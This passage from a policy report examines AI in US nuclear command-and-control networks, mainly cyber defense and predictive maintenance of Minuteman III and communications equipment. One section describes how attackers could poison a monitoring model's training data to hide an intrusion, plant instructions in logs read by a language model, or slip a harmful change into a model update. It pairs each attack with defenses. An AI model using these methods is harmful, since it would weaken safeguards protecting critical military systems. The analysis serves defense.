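In a missile attack there may be no time to rebuild a suspect network. If rebuilding takes 40 minutes and the warheads arrive in 20, keeping a suspect link open only for authenticated orders is better than having no link. Planners would have to write that rule in advance, because a defender trained on ordinary networks would tend to disconnect the link first.

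In July 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General announced an audit of whether the facilities of the National Military Command System can maintain uninterrupted command and control during disruptive events.

### Poisoned data and compromised suppliers

A defensive AI tool is also software that needs defending, and it may be the most attractive target in the network because it monitors all the traffic and can perhaps disconnect machines. The simplest protection is to give it few permissions and design the network to keep running if the tool fails.

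An attacker could alter, or "poison", the training data so that a monitoring model learns to treat one kind of intrusion as harmless. The model may still do well on every ordinary test. Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each batch of data came from and locking it against later changes. They can also retrain the model several times, leaving out a different source each time. If the model flags a staged intrusion only when the logs from one base are left out, developers should examine those logs for tampering.

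Some of the text in logs comes from outsiders and may contain instructions, which a language model reading the logs might follow. Testers can check for this by putting harmless instructions into sample logs. Even a model that passes the test should not be able to close an alert or change a setting based on what it reads.

Attackers could also get into the networks through suppliers. Hays lists supply-chain security among the problems that analog equipment did not have or had in a different form. Congress seems to share this concern, since it requires the quarterly briefings to cover break-ins at contractors that may have exposed NC3 designs. A 2022 GAO audit found weak oversight of subcontractors' cybersecurity at the National Nuclear Security Administration. That agency does not run NC3, but the Pentagon also relies on companies whose suppliers it may never deal with directly.

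A compromised supplier could hide a harmful change in a genuine update. A digital signature would not reveal it, because a signature shows only who approved the update. For ordinary software, two teams can build the program separately from the same source code and check that the results match. This works less well for a trained model, because nobody can interpret its millions of numbers, so testers have to compare how the old and new versions handle the same staged intrusions on a network isolated from the real one.

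The military can also lose a supplier. Defense Daily notes that in February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products after the company said it wanted oversight safeguards for its Pentagon work. Michael said the interest in Mythos was "independent" of the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's Claude model. If NC3 had depended on a service from the company, the order could have suddenly left a gap in its defenses. Any model used in NC3 would have to run on the military's own computers, with an older tool ready to replace it.

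In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind. A useful US review would include red teams, groups of experts who attack the whole network as an enemy would, with its AI tools and staff in place. These experts are scarce, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in 2022 that shortages of people and resources limited the Pentagon's ability to test against teams imitating other states. The red team should attack once with the AI tools running, once with them switched off and once while controlling them itself, and testers should count how many orders still reach the forces each time.

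## Predicting equipment failures and planning maintenance

A communications link can also fail because a part such as a fan or power supply wears out. At the March 2025 panel, Colonel Rose suggested using AI to find such parts before they fail. TWZ quotes her proposal to look for trends in historical data and use them "in a predictive manner" to manage maintenance, plan upgrades and reduce the risk of unexpected interruptions. Rose was deputy director for military communications and navigation at Space Systems Command, so by "our systems" she probably meant satellites, ground stations and terminals, some of which carry nuclear traffic. No public program for NC3 equipment appears to have followed.

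The Air Force has gone further with its Minuteman III missiles, paying for prediction software and looking for an AI tool to search the maintenance records. But NC3 is the network that directs these missiles, and this work does not show that anyone is using AI to maintain the network.

### From a sensor reading to a repair

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) uses a vehicle tire to explain three approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the tire stays on until it fails, and a failure at high speed could also damage the suspension. Under preventive maintenance, mechanics might replace the tire every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with the history of similar tires to estimate when this one needs replacing. Mechanics may use all three approaches for different parts of the same vehicle.

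For an amplifier in a satellite terminal, predictive maintenance would take four steps:

1. Collect records. Sensors log the amplifier's temperature and power use, and technicians log every repair, with the part's serial number, the fault and the date.
2. Estimate the risk. Software compares the amplifier with others that failed. If those ran unusually hot for a month beforehand, a hot amplifier gets a higher score.
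3. Schedule an inspection. A planner picks a day when a technician and a spare are available and another terminal can carry the traffic.
4. Record the result. The technician writes down what he found, even if nothing was wrong, and the software uses this in later estimates.

AI is useful mainly in the second step, and GAO notes that predictive maintenance does not always require it. A table of failure rates by age, for example, can be enough to forecast failures. Machine learning helps when the meaning of one reading depends on another. A high temperature may be harmless when an amplifier is under heavy load but suggest a problem when it is idle.

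Civilian companies report good results from predictive maintenance. In industry figures that GAO collected, it reduced roadside truck breakdowns by 20 percent, and one airline claims that more than 95 percent of its maintenance prompts are valid. But trucks and airliners run almost constantly and in large numbers, so their owners can learn from many failures. Some nuclear communications equipment is rare or on standby most of the time, so there may be fewer failures to learn from.

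### When an inspection pays

Suppose the military has 200 terminals of one type and four of them fail unexpectedly each year. A tool catches three of the four in time, but also flags 5 percent of the 196 sound terminals, which is about ten. Technicians then make about 13 inspections a year to prevent three outages. Leaving aside the price of the software, and assuming that an inspection always finds the fault, the inspections pay if:

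cost of one unplanned outage > 12.8 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3 inspections

A flagged terminal has a 23 percent chance of failing that year, which is well below the airline's 95 percent but far better than chance. If technicians picked 13 terminals at random each year, they would catch a failure about once every four years.

They could also inspect every terminal. The table assumes that a yearly inspection would catch all four faults.

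| Policy | Inspections per year | Unplanned outages per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for failures | 0 | 4 |
| Inspect flagged terminals | About 13 | 1 |
| Inspect every terminal | 200 | 0 |

Inspecting all 200 terminals instead of only the 13 flagged ones takes 187 more inspections and prevents one more outage. That may be worthwhile for terminals that might have to carry a launch order. However, technicians sometimes break what they inspect. If this happens in 2 percent of inspections, checking all the terminals causes four failures a year, as many as it prevents, while checking only the flagged ones causes about one every four years. For equipment that has to work at any moment, leaving sound units alone may matter more than saving money.

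### What the audits found

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services in 2007 to adopt it where feasible and beneficial. GAO found that by June 2022 they had not fully done so on any weapon system that it reviewed. In an audit that GAO cites, the DOD Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Some Army officials still considered the practice somewhat experimental. Army and Navy officials gave examples in which it may have prevented accidents on the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter, but the services generally had no measures for judging the results.

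That last problem has persisted. GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine. Six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. The Air Force had expected to finish its measures by December 2025 and its monitoring procedures by June 2026, but as of January it had given GAO no update on either. Without such measures, the Air Force would struggle to show that a new prediction tool works better than the maintenance schedule it already has.

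These audits are only indirect evidence about nuclear forces. GAO reviewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, but not uncrewed weapons or the Space Force, where Rose worked. A 2022 Navy instruction requires predictive maintenance on ships and submarines where it makes sense, but allows exceptions for ballistic missile systems.

### Sixty sources of Minuteman data

The Air Force designed the Minuteman III to last ten years. Young's *Programmed Depot Maintenance* recounts that the Air Force kept the missiles going for decades with a "fly-to-fail" approach, which favored keeping them on alert over preventive work. In fiscal year 2017, it began an eight-year cycle of overhauls for silos, launch control centers, boosters and engines. Managers also introduced a "predictive health measure", which Young does not describe as AI. This score compares the condition of each site within the cycle to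 help the missile wings decide where to send limited resources.

The Minuteman III's replacement, Sentinel, is late, so the Air Force may have to operate the older missile through 2050, which GAO says is 14 years longer than planned. This is the background to the solicitation mentioned earlier, which the Air Force published on July 24, 2026. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) described its contents in August.

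The Air Force keeps important Minuteman data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", including shared networks and local hard drives. It has no central way to manage them, so staff spend a lot of time working out when parts may need replacing. It wants an AI agent that can combine design drawings, maintenance data and other records in a "single, unified interface" in near-real time. The agent should also reduce manual compilation by a "measurable amount", which the Air Force would negotiate with the contractor. The first phase would cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and a later phase might add data classified as secret. The Air Force's notice does not propose using AI to launch or operate the missiles.

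The Air Force said earlier attempts at a central system failed "due to a range of challenges", but the passages quoted by Breaking Defense don't identify them. One of these attempts may have been Teamcenter, a data hub that the Minuteman program office hired Sabel Systems to create. McCrea, a captain in the program office, presented it in *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool* as a way to organize data and show the health of the missile fleet, which is close to what the Air Force requested in 2026. McCrea also wrote that converting the whole Minuteman system to digital form would not be cost-effective so late in its life. That argument is weaker now that the system may serve another 24 years.

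An AI agent may succeed where a conventional database failed, because it can read documents in many formats without anyone retyping them. However, it cannot supply a record that nobody made, and it may not be able to resolve conflicts between records. If two databases give different installation dates for the same valve, the agent can find both dates quickly, but someone may still have to visit the silo to learn which is right. Combining the records carries the same risk as pooling STRATCOM's data, because an enemy could learn much more from a complete list of weak parts and their sites than from any single repair record.

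The notice, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, is market research and carries no funding. Breaking Defense reported an August deadline for replies, but a summary of the notice gives October 8, so the center may have extended it. No contract for the tool had become public by early December. On December 1, *Amentum wins up to $5.24bn US Air Force ICBM support contract* (Singsit, 2026) reported a much larger order for engineering support across the missile programs. That order's stated purpose is systems engineering and integration, so it does not count as an award for the AI tool.

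### Finding a record, a supplier or a fault

The Minuteman notice mainly concerns searching maintenance data rather than predicting failures. A technician might ask which silos still have an old version of a valve. If the tool lists 12 silos with links to the records, the technician can check each one, but a thirteenth that the tool missed is harder to notice. There is no record to check a forecast that a valve will fail within six months, so testers can judge such forecasts only by following many valves and counting the failures. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center also asks for "assessment", so the tool might later include predictions.

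In July 2026, the Pentagon awarded Air, formerly Govini, a $31 million contract to analyze the suppliers behind the Minuteman III and Sentinel missiles until June 2029, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support*. Air's software should reveal, for example, that the only maker of a part is about to stop producing it. This analysis helps planners buy spares in time, but it does not predict which installed parts are about to break.

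In the clearest public case of failure prediction for the missiles, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center chose Virtualitics, an AI company, to apply its prediction software to Minuteman III maintenance after a competition for small businesses. Bryant (2021), in *AFNWC hosts inaugural Pitch Day for small business solutions to technical challenges*, reports that the competition took place in August 2021 and offered contracts of up to $1.5 million each. Virtualitics also worked for Air Force Global Strike Command. In AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022), the company promised a system that would recommend which parts to replace, explain each recommendation in writing, and take account of supplies and technicians' schedules.

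Virtualitics has since reported a five-year contract for maintenance software on several weapon systems, which Defense Daily covered in *Air Force Awards Virtualitics $46 Million To Bring AI To Weapons Maintenance*. Neither the company nor the Air Force appears to have published how many of the missile forecasts were right.

| Effort | Main job | Equipment | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose's proposal, 2025 | Predict failures | Military communications and navigation systems | Official remark |
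| Minuteman III notice, 2026 | Search and display data | Missiles and their sites | Solicitation |
| Air, 2026 | Find supply problems | Minuteman III and Sentinel | Contract |
| Virtualitics, from 2021 | Predict failures | Minuteman III | Contract |

Rose's proposal is the only one of these aimed at communications equipment, and it has the weakest evidence. Forecasting failures in missile equipment could also help NC3, because Minuteman launch control centers are part of the missile system and are where crews receive their orders. For example, a forecast could help maintainers keep a center's cooling working.

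### A correct forecast and no spare

Predicting that a part will fail is of little use if nobody can replace it. In Air University's *Overcoming the Nuclear Enterprise Sustainment Crisis*, Minuteman units report that many components no longer have a supplier, which has caused major backlogs. Flight tests also need parts, and GAO warns that the Air Force will have to manage that supply carefully over the missile's extended life.

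Planning software could help decide where scarce parts go, provided it accounts for the consequences of a failure as well as its likelihood. Suppose two terminals need a power supply and only one spare is left. The first terminal has a 30 percent chance of failing this year but has two working backups, while the second has a 15 percent chance and no backup. If terminals were ranked by likelihood of failure alone, the part would go to the first, even though losing the second would cut the link. The software should also never schedule work on a terminal and its only backup at the same time.

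### Why the data misleads

A tool is hard to evaluate when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the tool caught three of four failures, or 75 percent, but with so few cases its true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 99 percent. Ten years of the same performance, with 30 of 40 failures caught, would narrow that range to about 59 to 87 percent, but by then the military might have replaced the equipment. Technicians would also need more inspections to prevent each outage. If failures were ten times rarer and the tool's error rates stayed the same, the number would rise from 4.3 to about 34.

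Preventive maintenance removes some of the evidence that a model needs. If technicians replace every valve at eight years, nobody learns how often nine-year-old valves fail, which the Air Force would want to know if spares ran short. Acting on the model's warnings can also remove evidence. If technicians replace all 13 flagged amplifiers and write only "replaced", the records will show no failures in service, and a model retrained on them may no longer associate overheating with failure. To prevent this, the repair depot should test the removed parts and record which ones were failing. A part from a new supplier needs its own failure history, even if it fits the same socket.

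Poor records can also make a model look better than it is. If a technician repairs a radio on Monday but enters the failure on Friday, developers training the model to detect warning signs will give it readings from before Friday. Those readings include four days of data from after the radio broke, so the model appears to predict failures when it is only detecting repairs. Records can also miss failures. If someone restarts a radio without reporting it, the radio will be counted as one that never failed.

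Developers can catch much of this by training the model on records up to a certain date and testing it on later failures whose dates technicians have confirmed. They should also compare the model with a simple forecast based on age. If the model does no better, the military does not need AI for that part.

### A backup that only looks healthy

Operators notice when a transmitter in daily use fails, but a backup can stay broken for months because nobody is using it. Maintenance software, which Hays places in his low-risk group, could therefore affect a crisis without giving anyone advice about it.

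Suppose a backup transmitter has a 2 percent chance each year of developing a fault that only a full test can reveal. With monthly tests, a fault lasts half a month on average, so the chance that the backup is broken at any given moment is about 0.08 percent. If the tool keeps rating the transmitter as healthy and managers save work by testing it only once a year, a fault lasts six months on average. The chance then rises to 1 percent, 12 times as high, with no change in the tool's rating.

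One wrong assumption can affect many backups at once. If a supplier changes a component and the new version fails without warning, a model trained on the old version may rate every unit containing the new one as sound. More backups of the same type would then add little protection, as with the shared faults in routing.

The simplest safeguard is to let the tool move a backup's test earlier but never later. Technicians should also fully test a random sample of the units the tool has not flagged. In the 200-terminal example, testing 20 of the 187 unflagged units would catch a single missed fault only about one time in nine. But if a bad component had disabled 30 of the 187, the same sample would include at least one of them more than 97 percent of the time.
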